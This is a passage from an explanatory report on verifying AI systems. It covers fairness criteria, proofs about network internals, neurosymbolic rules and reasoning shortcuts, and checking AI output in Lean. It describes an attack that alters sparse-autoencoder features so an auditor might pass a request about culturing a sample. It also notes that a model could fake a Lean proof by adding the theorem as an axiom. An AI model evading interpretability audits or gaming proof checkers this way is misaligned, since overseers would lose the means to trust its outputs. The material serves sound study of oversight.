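Separation holds, but independence and sufficiency fail. To raise the repayment rate among approved applicants in group B to 90%, the bank would have to treat that group more strictly, which would change its error rates. Given these repayment rates, a solver asked to satisfy both separation and sufficiency would return "unsatisfiable" for any imperfect model, so more training or better data cannot remove the conflict unless it makes prediction perfect. If the groups' repayment rates are close, however, a model may nearly meet both criteria.

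### Proxies, labels and the choice of criterion

An individual fairness check cannot detect proxies. It changes the protected feature and leaves everything else fixed, so a program that never reads that feature always passes. Albarghouthi and colleagues describe a hiring program that has no access to ethnicity. It hires people who attended one of the five top-ranked colleges, or who have enough experience to make up for a lower-ranked one. But in the population model, members of a minority attend colleges ranked five places lower on average, and FairSquare proves that the program fails the group test with ε = 0.1. When the program gives five times as much weight to experience, FairSquare proves that it passes.

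This result depends on the line in the population model that links ethnicity to college rank. Without that line, the original program would pass too. A verifier can work out the consequences of a proxy only if somebody has included it in the population model.

Separation and sufficiency both compare the model's decisions with recorded outcomes, so wrong labels can make a proof of either misleading. Suppose that 100 of the refused applicants in group B are recorded as defaulters but would in fact have repaid. The group then has 600 people who would repay, of whom the bank approved 300, or 50%, compared with 60% in group A. The records count only 500 such people in group B, which makes its approval rate 60% as well, so a proof of separation based on the records would not reveal the difference. Independence does not use outcomes, so wrong labels in the test data cannot distort it, but it requires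 equal approval rates even when the groups' true repayment rates differ.

The bank can use a solver to find out which criteria are compatible, but not to choose between them. Separation matters most to people who were refused a loan they would have repaid, and the bank cannot check separation because it has no repayment records for them. It can check whether approved applicants in each group repay equally often, but this is only half of sufficiency because it leaves out everyone the bank turned away.

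## Can a claim about a network's inner workings be proved?

A proof that the loan network approves everyone in a set of applicants does not show how the network reaches its decisions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find this out by studying what the parts of a trained network do. They describe features, which are patterns of activity that a person can name, and circuits, which are groups of parts that carry out a task together. They usually test a description on sample inputs, for example by switching a part off and checking whether the outputs change. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe a case in which two research groups gave explanations of the same model that seemed valid but contradicted each other.

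A description has to be turned into a specification before anyone can prove it. Suppose a researcher concludes that neuron h2 has no influence on the loan network's decisions. She could test this by setting h2 to zero for a thousand applicants and checking that no decision changes. To prove it, a verifier would compare two copies of the network, one with h2 and one without, and search for an applicant whom they treat differently. If h2 is zero, the copies give the same score. If h2 is active, income exceeds debt by more than 0.5. The full network then scores 0.5 in group 0 and 0.3 in group 1, and the copy without h2 scores even higher. Both copies approve, so the verifier finds no such applicant. This proves that the circuit consisting of h1 alone makes the same decisions as the full network.

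The exact claim matters. If the researcher had claimed that h2 does not affect the score, an applicant with income 1 and no debt would be a counterexample, because h2 lowers that applicant's score from 1 to 0.5.

Provable circuit discovery finds such circuits automatically, with a guarantee. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) cites work by Hadad, Katz and Bassan from the same year that does this for vision models. Language models are harder to analyse, and the first proofs about transformers' inner workings used a toy task.

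### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn an explanation of how a model works into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy from its weights. A separate mathematical argument shows that, for any model of the same design, this minimum is never higher than the true average accuracy over all inputs. The proof consists of this argument and a record of the program's run, and its length is measured by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

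Without an explanation of how a model works, a program can find the model's exact accuracy by running it on every possible input, but this takes far too long for most models. The program can also return a minimum accuracy of zero, which is always valid but useless. An explanation identifies cases that the program does not need to check separately. A better explanation should therefore give a shorter proof, or a higher minimum from a proof of the same length.

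Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model had one layer with a single attention head, the component that sets how much weight each item in the input gets. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to test them all, and the models were right on 99.92% of them on average.

The researchers worked out how one model did the task and confirmed that the others did it the same way. The head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies what it gives weight to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so if the input contains 50 and 49, the 50 gets about 77% of their combined weight. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When the researchers removed the part of the head's weighting that depends on position, average accuracy was 99.93%.

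They wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees. The table shows some of them, with averages over the 151 models.

| Proof strategy | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Split the model into its parts and assume the worst about order | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also use the explanation of what the parts do | 70.2% | 2 million |
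| The same, without one refinement | 34.9% | 2 million |

The second proof only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It is about four million times shorter than the first and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The next step makes the proof only 16 times shorter but lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. The guarantee does not depend on length alone, since one refinement doubles it while keeping the proof about the same length.

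Gross and colleagues measure how much a proof leaves unexplained by counting the dimensions in which it has to treat the model's behaviour as arbitrary. The first proof has about a billion such dimensions, the second has 16,000 and the third has 8,000. Across all their strategies, shorter proofs were associated with more understanding. They also found suggestive evidence that an explanation closer to what the model does loses less accuracy as the proof gets shorter.

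#### Unexplained error

The guarantees weaken because no explanation covers everything in the model. In an ordinary test, a researcher might set the unexplained parts to zero, but a proof has to hold even if those parts take their worst possible values.

The loan network shows how much this can weaken a proof. If incomes and debts are spread evenly, the network approves 32% of group 0. Suppose an explanation covers h1, but we know only that h2 lies between 0 and 0.5. The score could then be up to 0.5 lower than h1, so approval is certain only for people whose income exceeds their debt by more than 0.7. They make up 4.5% of the group. Yet setting h2 to zero would not change any decisions. With a second unexplained neuron of the same kind, we could not prove that anyone would be approved.

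Small errors in each part of a model may largely cancel out in practice, but a proof cannot rely on this unless somebody explains why they do. Gross and colleagues call this problem "compounding structureless errors" and consider it a key challenge for the method. A large language model has many more parts in which such errors can build up. The researchers also tested 604 models trained on lists of other lengths, but only on the same simple task.

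Ayonrinde and Jaburi compared compact proofs with three other approaches to interpretability and judged compact proofs promising because the approach takes into account many of the qualities that philosophers look for in a good explanation. Their comparison concerns the form of the explanations and does not show that the proofs can be extended to larger models. Two papers from 2026 prove narrower claims about much larger models.

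### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Researchers rarely read a language model's neurons directly, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Instead, they train a second network to stand in for part of the model and read that. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for every word, which the next layer updates. A sparse autoencoder converts this list into a much longer list of features, most of them zero, and is trained to rebuild the original numbers from those features. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, one autoencoder turns 768 numbers into 24,576 features, of which about 74 are active at a time. A transcoder has the same structure but is trained to reproduce the output of the layer's neurons instead of its own input.

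Another language model then labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it. These labels describe the stand-in, so an auditor can use them to understand the original model only if the two match.

Ladner and Althoff tested stand-ins for models from five families. In each test sentence, they picked a word with several meanings and reworded the text before it. They ran all the versions through the model and recorded the numbers at the chosen word in each layer. The lowest and highest values of each number define a box, which contains every recorded version and many combinations of values that perhaps no sentence would produce. They then used gradient steps to search the box for the point where the 20 strongest features differed most from those of the original sentence.

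The table gives the overlap between the two lists, averaged over layers. Overlap is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one, so two lists of 20 with 11 features in common would score 0.38.

| Model | Autoencoder, one synonym | Autoencoder, full rewording | Transcoder, one synonym | Transcoder, full rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
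| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.20 | not tested | not tested |

In their main example, Ladner and Althoff give Gemma 2 2B a request for instructions on how to "culture a sample". Four of the eight strongest features have biological labels, such as "mold growth". After the attack all four are gone from the list, so an auditor might let the request through. Their appendix shows that the search found the altered list at a point inside the box, and they do not show that any actual sentence produces it. They nevertheless present the change as the effect of replacing a word with a synonym, such as "someone" with "somebody".

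A changed list also does not prove that the stand-in is at fault, because the model's own behaviour may have changed. GPT-2 predicted a different next word after 21% of the single-synonym changes. A stable list is not enough either, since a stand-in that always showed the same features would be stable but useless to an auditor.

#### The verified gap

Ladner and Althoff therefore also checked how closely the stand-in matches the model. They call a stand-in δ-equivalent to the model on a box if, at every point in the box, each of its outputs is within δ of the model's. Their verifier runs the stand-in alongside the part of the model that it replaces, subtracts one output from the other, and uses zonotopes to bound the difference. Repeated runs find the smallest δ that the verifier can prove, and attacks find the largest difference at any tested point. The true worst case lies between these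 two values.

A small δ means that the numbers are close, but the decisions can still differ. For an applicant who scores 0.201, an error of 0.001 would be enough to change the decision. Conversely, using h1 alone in place of the loan network's score would require a δ of 0.5 but leave every decision the same.

For the autoencoder at GPT-2's layer 1, the verifier typically proved a δ below 1, about as much as the model's own numbers differed under such changes. The gap grew in later layers, but so did the differences found by attacks, so the verifier's loose bounds cannot fully explain the growth. Ladner and Althoff suggest that the later layers of the stand-in may be too far from the model for a meaningful interpretation. They verified transcoders only for GPT-2, and these generally had larger gaps. For the other models they verified autoencoders, whose gaps were also larger in deeper layers.

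The Llama autoencoder shows that a verifier can bound the numbers while establishing very little about the features. The autoencoder keeps only the 32 strongest of its 131,072 features. At layer 1, with full rewordings, the verifier proved a median δ of about 1.9, but for 131,037 of the features it could not determine whether each would be kept or dropped across the whole box.

#### Training for a closer match

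Verification-aware training applies the idea of certified training to the gap between the stand-in and the model. On the autoencoder for GPT-2's layer 6, it lowered the verified δ by about 90%. The average number of active features also fell from 74 to 14, which leaves a shorter list to read.

The gap is still large. After training, the median δ was about 50, and it was above 870 for a quarter of the test sentences, while the boxes typically extended only about 0.7 in each direction. The true gap may be smaller, but nobody has proved that it is. For very small boxes, where each number could change by only 0.01, training made the result worse, raising the median δ from 11 to 30.

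It also didn't make the feature list much more reliable. Only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed in the list throughout the box. To prove that a feature stays, the verifier compares its lowest possible value with the highest possible values of the others. Suppose we want the top two of three features, whose values range from 5 to 7, from 2 to 6 and from 1 to 4. The first is certain to stay, because only one other feature can reach its lowest value, 5. The second might drop out, because both others can reach 2. Like other interval calculations, this test is conservative, so more than three features may actually stay in the list.

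The guarantees also hold only inside each box. Ladner and Althoff built the boxes layer by layer from recorded values, rather than calculating everything that a set of sentences could produce in later layers. A rewording that they did not run could therefore fall outside a box, and the results for separate layers do not establish a result about the whole model. Connecting them would require a proof that everything leaving one layer fits inside the box for the next. Ladner and Althoff propose this as future work and say that their box at layer 6 is about five times too small for it.

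### Attention heads in GPT-2

Other researchers try to prove claims about the model's own attention heads instead of a stand-in. In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "After Maria and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the book to". They labelled two heads in the first layer, 0.1 and 0.10, as "duplicate-token heads", which detect that a name has appeared before.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested both heads on 60 sentences of this kind. They tried to prove that, at the second occurrence of the name, each head still gives the most weight to the same word when every number in the input embeddings changes by up to a stated radius.

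| Head | Behaved as described on the original sentence | Certified at radius 0.0005 | Certified at 0.001 | Certified at 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 60 of 60 | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 36 of 60 | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |

The certificates show that the same label covers two heads with very different stability. Head 0.1 failed to behave as described on 24 of the original sentences, so Zhang and colleagues overstate the point when they say that inspecting single inputs could not have revealed this difference. A circuit made of both heads was certified on only one sentence in 60.

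The radius is tiny. In BERT-tiny, another model that Zhang and colleagues tested, the two most similar words are 0.03 apart, which is 60 times the smallest radius in the table. The guarantee therefore covers slight numerical changes but not replacing a word with a synonym.

Part of the method relies on the fact that a head's weights always add up to 1. Suppose the weight on the first word lies between 0.5 and 0.7, on the second between 0.2 and 0.5, and on the third between 0.1 and 0.3. The first and third weights add up to at least 0.6, so the second can be at most 0.4, and the first word always gets the most weight. Without the fixed total, the ranges would allow the first two words to tie at 0.5. The same reasoning gives limits on the total weight that a head puts on a chosen group of words, and on how widely it spreads its attention.

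#### Errors estimated from samples

In the first layer, Zhang and colleagues calculate the limits for the leading word entirely by formula. In later layers, they must first enclose every output the earlier layers could produce. They approximate those layers by a linear function and add a margin for the approximation error. A proof needs a margin large enough for every point within the radius, but Zhang and colleagues estimate the margin from 30 sampled points. They measure how much the model's slopes change at those points, take the largest change, and multiply it by a safety factor. An eight-word input to GPT-2 has 6,144 numbers, so 30 points cover very little of the space.

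Their check of GPT-2's next-word predictions also used a sampled estimate. With a safety factor of 1.5, the program wrongly certified two predictions, which an attack then changed. After they raised the factor to 2, attacks found no errors in 450 checks of the outputs of GPT-2 and BERT-tiny. This is useful evidence that the estimates are usually large enough, but a sound verifier cannot rely on such estimates, so these later results are not proofs.

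Zhang and colleagues reply that a formula can always give a safe margin, which is much larger than the sampled one. On a small test model, it was at least 75 times as large. But they did not use the safe margin for the certificates they report, and a sampled margin smaller than the safe one may be too small. Using the safe margin would probably leave few certificates.

Two figures in the paper's tables also appear to conflict. A sound method cannot certify a larger share of cases than the share that survive an attack on the same cases. Yet in GPT-2's first layer, at radius 0.005, the program certified the total weight on chosen words in 85.4% of cases, while only 44.8% survived. Either the two figures measure different things or some certificates are wrong. The figures for the leading word in that layer do not conflict. At radius 0.001, the program certified 70.2% of cases and 72.7% survived.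 The result for heads 0.10 and 0.1 concerns the leading word, so it is the better supported of the paper's claims about GPT-2.

Even a correct certificate of stability does not show that a head matters. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 1,218 parameters and two attention heads. They could remove either head without reducing accuracy on ordinary inputs. The head with the more stable attention was the less useful one, because the task required attention to follow a marked word. Over 20 training runs, they compared two ways of choosing which head to remove. Models averaged 84.5% accuracy under attack when the more stable head was removed, and 78.5% when the head with the smaller gradient was removed.

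### From features to reasons

A feature label is less direct evidence than the rules MYCIN printed, because it is one model's summary of the texts that activate part of a second network, and that second network approximates the one being audited. Before treating the label as a reason for an output, an auditor needs to know that the approximation is close, the label is accurate, and the feature influenced that output.

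The proofs about autoencoders and transcoders address only the first of these conditions, and so far the gaps they allow are mostly wide. No verifier can check a label such as "mold growth" until somebody defines precisely which inputs it covers. Ladner and Althoff cite two findings that give reason for caution. Labels for autoencoders trained on models with random weights scored about as well in automatic tests as labels for autoencoders trained on trained models. Autoencoders trained on the same model and data also learned different features, so the features an auditor sees depend partly on which autoencoder she uses.

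Influence on the output is easier to specify, as the proof about h2 shows, but that proof covered a network with two neurons. In a language model, an auditor can still test a suspected reason, one input at a time, by switching a feature off and seeing whether the answer changes. The absence of a feature is weaker evidence than its presence. If the autoencoder never learned a feature for dangerous biology, its list of features will look harmless whatever the model is computing.

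## Can rules and learning be combined in one system?

Neurosymbolic AI combines written rules with neural networks, which can classify images but have no rules to print. The expert system MYCIN could print its rules, but a physician had to type in the result of the gram stain because its rules could not interpret a microscope slide. In a neurosymbolic system, a network usually turns raw data into named symbols, such as "pedestrian" or "the digit 4", and written rules draw conclusions from the symbols. A bank could use a network to read scanned payslips and still keep its loan policy in writing.

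The main designs differ in what passes between the network and the rules, and this determines how much of the system a person can read.

| Design | What passes between them | What a person can read | What stays opaque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network supplies symbols to a logic program | probabilities of symbols, with corrections during training | the rules, and the symbols in each case | how the network recognised the symbols |
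| Rules as a training penalty | a penalty, during training only | the rules that the network was meant to learn | the whole network, including whether it obeys the rules |
| Rules enforced on the output | the network's answer | the limits on the answer | why the network chose one permitted answer over another |
| Rules extracted from a trained network | the network's decisions | a copy of the network's behaviour | where the copy and the network differ, unless somebody checks |

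### DeepProbLog

*Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019) presents a programming language whose rules can call a neural network. The first test uses a two-line program to add two handwritten digits. One line declares a network that gives each image a probability of being each digit from 0 to 9. The other defines the total of two images as the sum of their digits. The training examples are pairs of images labelled only with their totals.

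Suppose the digits in a pair of images add up to 1. The network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 0 and 0.1 of being a 1. For the second image, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.6. The total can be 1 in two ways, as 0 + 1 or 1 + 0, so the program gives it a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.5. Training adjusts the network to raise this probability. Adding 0.01 to the first image's probability of being a 0 would raise the total's probability by 0.006, while adding 0.01 to its probability of being a 1 would raise the total's by only 0.002. Training therefore favours reading the first image as a 0.

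Manhaeve and colleagues compared the program with a network that had to learn the totals directly.

| Training pairs | DeepProbLog | Network without rules |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 97.2% | 93.5% |
| 3,000 | 92.2% | 78.3% |
| 300 | 67.2% | 23.6% |

DeepProbLog has to learn only ten digits, while the other network has to learn a hundred combinations of digits. With 300 pairs, however, DeepProbLog's accuracy varied widely from run to run. The researchers made a small change to the program so that it could add two-digit numbers, and it got 93.4% of the totals right without further training. A network without rules reached 60.9% after training on 15,000 examples of the new task.

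The main drawback is the computation needed to add up the probabilities of every combination of symbols that fits the answer. Each new yes-or-no symbol can double the number of combinations. DeepProbLog reduces this computation by compiling the rules into a compact formula that it can reuse.

### Rules as a training penalty

A network can also learn a rule through a penalty for breaking it. Suppose a bank has a rule against lending to anyone with a recent default, and its network gives an applicant a 70% probability of having a recent default and a 40% probability of approval. If the two outputs are independent, the probability of breaking the rule is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, and the probability of obeying it is 0.72. The semantic loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of obeying the rule, here 0.33. Training reduces this penalty along with the ordinary prediction error. If the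 probability of approval falls to 10%, the penalty falls to 0.07.

The rules have no role after training, as Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*. The network can therefore break them on a new applicant, even if it rarely did so in training. A verifier could search for such an applicant, though scale limits this search as it limits any proof about a network.

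Logic tensor networks replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, so that training can raise a rule's degree of truth in small steps. By default, the degree of "A and B" is the product of the degrees of A and B. If "high income" is true to degree 0.6, then "high income and high income" is true only to degree 0.36, although the two statements are logically equivalent. The wording of a rule can therefore affect what the network learns. Logic tensor networks use the rules when they answer as well as during training, but their answers can still contradict the rules.

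Abductive learning works backwards from the correct answer. If the network reads a 3 and a 4 but the correct total is 8, the program looks for the nearest pair of digits that adds up to 8 and trains the network on those. It might choose 3 and 5, or 4 and 4, but at most one of these pairs can be right.

### Rules on the output and rules from the network

Another option is to correct the network's answers. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, mention PiShield, which adds a layer that guarantees the output satisfies the rules for any input. If the application form records a default, such a layer can guarantee a refusal. But if a network has to find the default in a scanned bank statement, the layer can guarantee a refusal only when the network finds it.

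Rule extraction produces a list of rules that imitates a trained network. Two rules are enough for the loan network, one for each group. They require a gap between income and debt of more than 0.2 for one group and more than 0.4 for the other, so anyone who reads them can see the bias.

Extraction is harder if each condition can mention only one feature, as in most rule lists. One such rule for group 0 is "approve if income is above 0.6 and debt is below 0.4". If incomes and debts are spread evenly, this rule covers half of the people the network approves in that group, and no single rule of this form can cover more without approving someone the network refuses. With n rules, the largest share that can be covered is n/(n + 1), so three rules can cover 75%, but covering 99% takes 99 rules. The bank would have to choose between a long list and an inaccurate one, and Cynthia Rudin's objection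 to approximate explanations applies to the inaccurate one. A solver can at least search for an applicant on whom the list and the network disagree.

### Reasoning shortcuts

Symbols make a system readable only if they mean what their names suggest, and training often fails to ensure this. Marconato and colleagues describe a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and may otherwise go. Its network is trained on camera images labeled with the correct action. A network that mistakes every pedestrian for a red light, and every red light for a pedestrian, will still obey the rule and choose the correct action every time, so training will not correct it. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. More data of the same kind would not help, because swapping the two symbols never changes the action.

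Confusing pedestrians with red lights matters when someone relies on the network's symbols. If a passenger asks why the car stopped for a pedestrian, the system will report a red light that does not exist. If engineers reuse the network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in emergencies, the ambulance may drive towards people on the road. A verifier could prove that the car stops for every "pedestrian", but the proof would apply to whatever the network labels as one. Similarly, if a bank refuses people for either a recent default or an unstable income, its system could confuse the two and give every refused applicant a precise but false reason.

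A network can also satisfy a rule without learning anything useful. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) points out that a network can satisfy "if P then Q" by always predicting that P is false. Manhaeve and colleagues saw a similar shortcut when they trained DeepProbLog on sets of three images in which the third digit was the sum of the first two. The network soon classified every image as a 0, which satisfied the rule because 0 + 0 = 0.

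#### How often they occur

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) reports how often shortcuts appeared in models that had learned their task almost perfectly, with about 30 models for each method. In digit addition, 97% of the DeepProbLog models, 83% of those with semantic loss and all of the logic tensor networks had learned a shortcut, even though the training data included every possible pair of digits. These models processed both images together, so they could, for example, report the two digits in the wrong order. When the researchers made the models process each image separately, as the original DeepProbLog program does, none learned a shortcut.

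Separate processing was not enough when the training data left out some combinations. In another test, the researchers used only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each with two even or two odd digits. A total of 8 from a 2 and a 6 could then equally have come from a 3 and a 5. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and penalise both missed and false identifications.

| Method | Totals | Digits | Digits after three remedies |
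|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 | 96.2 |
| Semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 | 47.2 |
| Logic tensor networks | 98.1 | 0.3 | 98.5 |

The models got most totals right while misreading almost every digit. The remedies were to label some of the digits, penalise models that used only a few of the ten digits, and make models reconstruct each image from their reading of it. No remedy was enough on its own for any of the methods.

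The researchers also trained DeepProbLog on real driving scenes, each described by 21 yes-or-no concepts. It scored 71 for the actions and 39 for the concepts. Labelling the concepts raised the concept score to 61 but lowered the action score to 68.

#### Detecting and removing them

Task accuracy cannot reveal a shortcut, but a solver can sometimes rule shortcuts out before training. Takemura and colleagues ask whether the rules allow only one interpretation of the symbols. In their example, a network has four outputs meant to represent the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The rules require the first and fourth to add up to 3, and the second and third to do the same. Eight one-to-one assignments of digits to outputs satisfy both rules, but only one is correct. Adding a rule that the second output is 1, as they suggest, leaves two assignments rather than the four they report, because the third output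 must then be 2 and only the 0 and the 3 can still change places.

Their program searches for an assignment that satisfies the rules but differs from the intended one. If none exists, the rules determine the meaning of every symbol, provided that each symbol stands for a different thing. The search can take exponential time in the worst case, and somebody has to write down the intended meanings. If the search finds other assignments, a second program can add rules until only the intended one is left. But Marconato and colleagues point out that the rules can't always be changed. For example, nobody can change the rules of addition to make the digits easier to identify.

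More varied examples can help. If the only training pairs are a 4 and a 5 with the total 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the total 5, many readings fit. Adding a pair of 5s with the total 10 fixes the 5, and therefore the 4. A second task can also help. If the system must also predict the product of the 4 and the 5, which is 20, only those two digits fit, although the system could still swap them. In the 2023 experiments, models trained on sums alone scored about zero on the digits, while models trained on both sums and products scored at least 98.

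Labels are the most direct remedy, and a few are sometimes enough. Manhaeve and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on pictures of two coins, telling it only whether both showed the same side. In 100 runs, it found the intended meanings 11 times and another consistent interpretation, such as heads and tails swapped, 33 times. It found no solution in the other 56. With ten additional examples that gave the side of one coin, it found the intended meanings in 92% of runs.

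In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) also use a handful of labelled examples and make the network compare each new input with them. They report large improvements on both artificial tasks and the driving scenes. But the review by Marconato and colleagues lists four remedies tried on the driving scenes, including this one and full labelling, and none prevented every shortcut. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) present a set of tests for shortcuts and call the problem of learning good concepts far from solved.

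If a shortcut remains, the system can at least warn its users. A method called bears trains five to ten networks and encourages them to interpret the symbols differently. If half of them label a shape a pedestrian and the other half a red light, the average confidence in each label is 50%, and the user knows not to rely on either. Confidence stays high for symbols whose meaning the rules and data determine.

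### Language models as authors of rules

The cost of obtaining rules from experts helped end the market for expert systems. A language model could reduce that cost by turning a bank's written policy into a rule base or a logic program, which a credit officer would then correct. The model might also add common sense that experts forget to mention, such as the fact that a teenager cannot have held a job for twenty years.

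Vibecheck, the verifier written largely by a language model, shows how far a model can get in writing formal software under expert direction. Vibecheck could be compared with other tools on thousands of questions in the verification competition, but a bank that asks a language model for a rule base has no such test of whether the rules express what the bank meant.

A plausible mistranslation can be hard to notice. Suppose a bank's policy reads, "We lend to people with a high income and low debt, unless they have recently defaulted." A language model might write one rule that approves people with a high income, low debt and no recent default, and another that refuses everyone with a recent default. A solver would find no conflict between these rules, but the policy doesn't require the bank to refuse everyone with a recent default, and the bank may have wanted a credit officer to consider them.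 With only the first rule, the check for gaps would have shown that no rule covered these people, and somebody would have had to decide how to treat them. The second rule fills the gap, so the check gives no warning. The model also has to choose a figure for "high income", and the solver will accept any figure.

The work therefore shifts from writing rules to reviewing them. This would have only partly helped DEC's engineers, who found it harder to predict how a new XCON rule would interact with thousands of others than to write it. It also becomes less clear who is responsible for the rules. Clancey could ask MYCIN's physicians why a rule was there, but a language model asked the same question may make up a justification after the fact.

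Researchers also use large pretrained models instead of people to label concepts. Marconato and colleagues warn that this can introduce many errors, and cite a 2025 finding that such models can get even basic concepts wrong.

A system that learns its rules from data has more ways to go wrong, because both the rules and the symbols can be mistaken. Suppose a model must output 1 if the sum of two digits is odd and 0 if it is even, but its training data never include an even digit followed by an odd one. It could represent even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1, and learn to subtract the second digit's value from the first's. This gives the correct answer for every training example, but for a 2 followed by a 3 it gives -1 instead of 1. Marconato and colleagues report that labelling the concepts does not necessarily lead such a model to the correct rules.

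### Structure and scale

Many researchers doubt that written rules are worth the effort. In *On the relevance of logic for AI*, Belle quotes the neural-network researcher Terrence Sejnowski, who says that early vision programs worked in a "blocks world" of identically painted blocks under fixed lighting. They failed on real scenes, which vary in so many ways that there may be no simple model of them. He says language software became practical only when the networks' complexity approached that of the real world. Geoffrey Hinton went further in 2020 and predicted that deep learning would be able to do everything, although Belle notes that his position seems to have changed since.

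Belle replies that critics often think only of the simplest kind of logic, in which every statement is either true or false and concerns separate objects. Other logics allow degrees of truth, attach probabilities to formulas, or describe quantities that vary continuously, as the solver's formulas for the loan network do. He also cites experiments in which networks needed fewer examples when their training included explicit rules. And he argues that testing whether a system is capable of deduction requires a definition of deduction, which logic provides.

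These points show that logic can express far more than its critics assume, but they do not fully answer Sejnowski, because somebody still has to find the rules. DeepProbLog's results partly support both sides. Its lead over the network without rules was 44 percentage points with 300 training pairs but only 4 with 30,000, so data largely made up for the missing rule. On two-digit numbers, however, the network without rules was more than 30 points behind even after training on 15,000 examples. These were small networks from 2019, so the results are weak evidence about the largest models of 2026.

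Addition is also an unusually favourable case, because its rule is short, exact and already known. Nobody has a comparable rule for recognising a pedestrian. Sejnowski himself allows that a hybrid might work, and most neurosymbolic systems already use a network for recognition and rules for the rest.

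## Can an AI system's output be checked without understanding the system?

A bank that asks a language model to write its loan rules can't see why the model chose each rule, but a solver can still check the rules for conflicts and gaps. Mathematicians and programmers now use the same approach for much harder work. An opaque model produces an answer and a proof that it is correct, and a small program checks the proof. If the proof passes, it doesn't matter whether the model found it by careful reasoning or trial and error. Network verifiers that write out proofs for a separate checker work the same way. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) treats formal proof as a form of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work is too extensive or difficult for people to check directly.

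The method depends on answers being much easier to check than to find. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) presents a set of tests in which a language model, called "Merlin", searches for evidence and a simple program, "Arthur", checks it. In one kind of task, Merlin has to find a number with given remainders. A small example would be a number below 105 that leaves remainders of 2, 3 and 2 when divided by 3, 5 and 7. If Merlin submits 23, Arthur only has to confirm that 23 = 2 + 7 × 3 = 3 + 4 × 5 = 2 + 3 × 7.

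### How Lean checks a theorem

Most of this work uses Lean, a proof assistant in which people or AI models write proofs as code. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks every step. It can check the argument about the bank's two conflicting rules, in which H stands for a high income, L for low debt, D for a recent default and A for approval:

```
theorem conflict (H L D A : Prop)
    (r1 : H ∧ L → A) (r2 : D → ¬A) :
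    ¬(H ∧ L ∧ D) :=
  fun x => r2 x.2.2 (r1 ⟨x.1, x.2.1⟩)
```

The first three lines are the statement. If Rule 1 (r1) and Rule 2 (r2) both hold, nobody has a high income, low debt and a recent default. The last line is the proof. Lean treats a proof of "if P then Q" as a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q, so the kernel can check the line by working out what each part produces:

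1. x is an assumed proof of H ∧ L ∧ D. Its parts x.1, x.2.1 and x.2.2 are proofs of H, L and D.
2. ⟨x.1, x.2.1⟩ combines the first two into a proof of H ∧ L.
3. r1 turns that into a proof of A.
4. r2 turns the proof of D into a proof of ¬A, which Lean defines as "if A then False".
5. Applying this to the proof of A gives a proof of False.

The whole line therefore turns a proof of H ∧ L ∧ D into a proof of False. Lean defines ¬(H ∧ L ∧ D) as a function that does this, so the kernel accepts the line as a proof of the statement. If the line had used x.2.1 instead of x.2.2, it would have given r2 a proof of L where a proof of D is required, and the kernel would have rejected the line.

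Longer Lean proofs usually consist of commands that tell Lean to construct a proof term. A bug in those commands can't make a false theorem pass, because Lean's kernel checks the term they construct.

### What people still have to trust

Lean's kernel could have bugs, as other parts of Lean have had, so programmers have written versions of it in several languages. A bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*).

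A proof also depends on its axioms, the statements that Lean accepts without proof. Lean has three standard axioms, which are roughly that statements that imply each other are equal, that one can pick an item from any collection known not to be empty, and that items count as equal once a definition groups them together. An author can add more, and a model that added the theorem as an axiom could "prove" it in one line. Lean can list every axiom a proof uses, so an added axiom is easy to detect.

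Some authors also save time by trusting more software. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) uses Lean to check a large data file by running compiled code in 472 theorems, so those results depend on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

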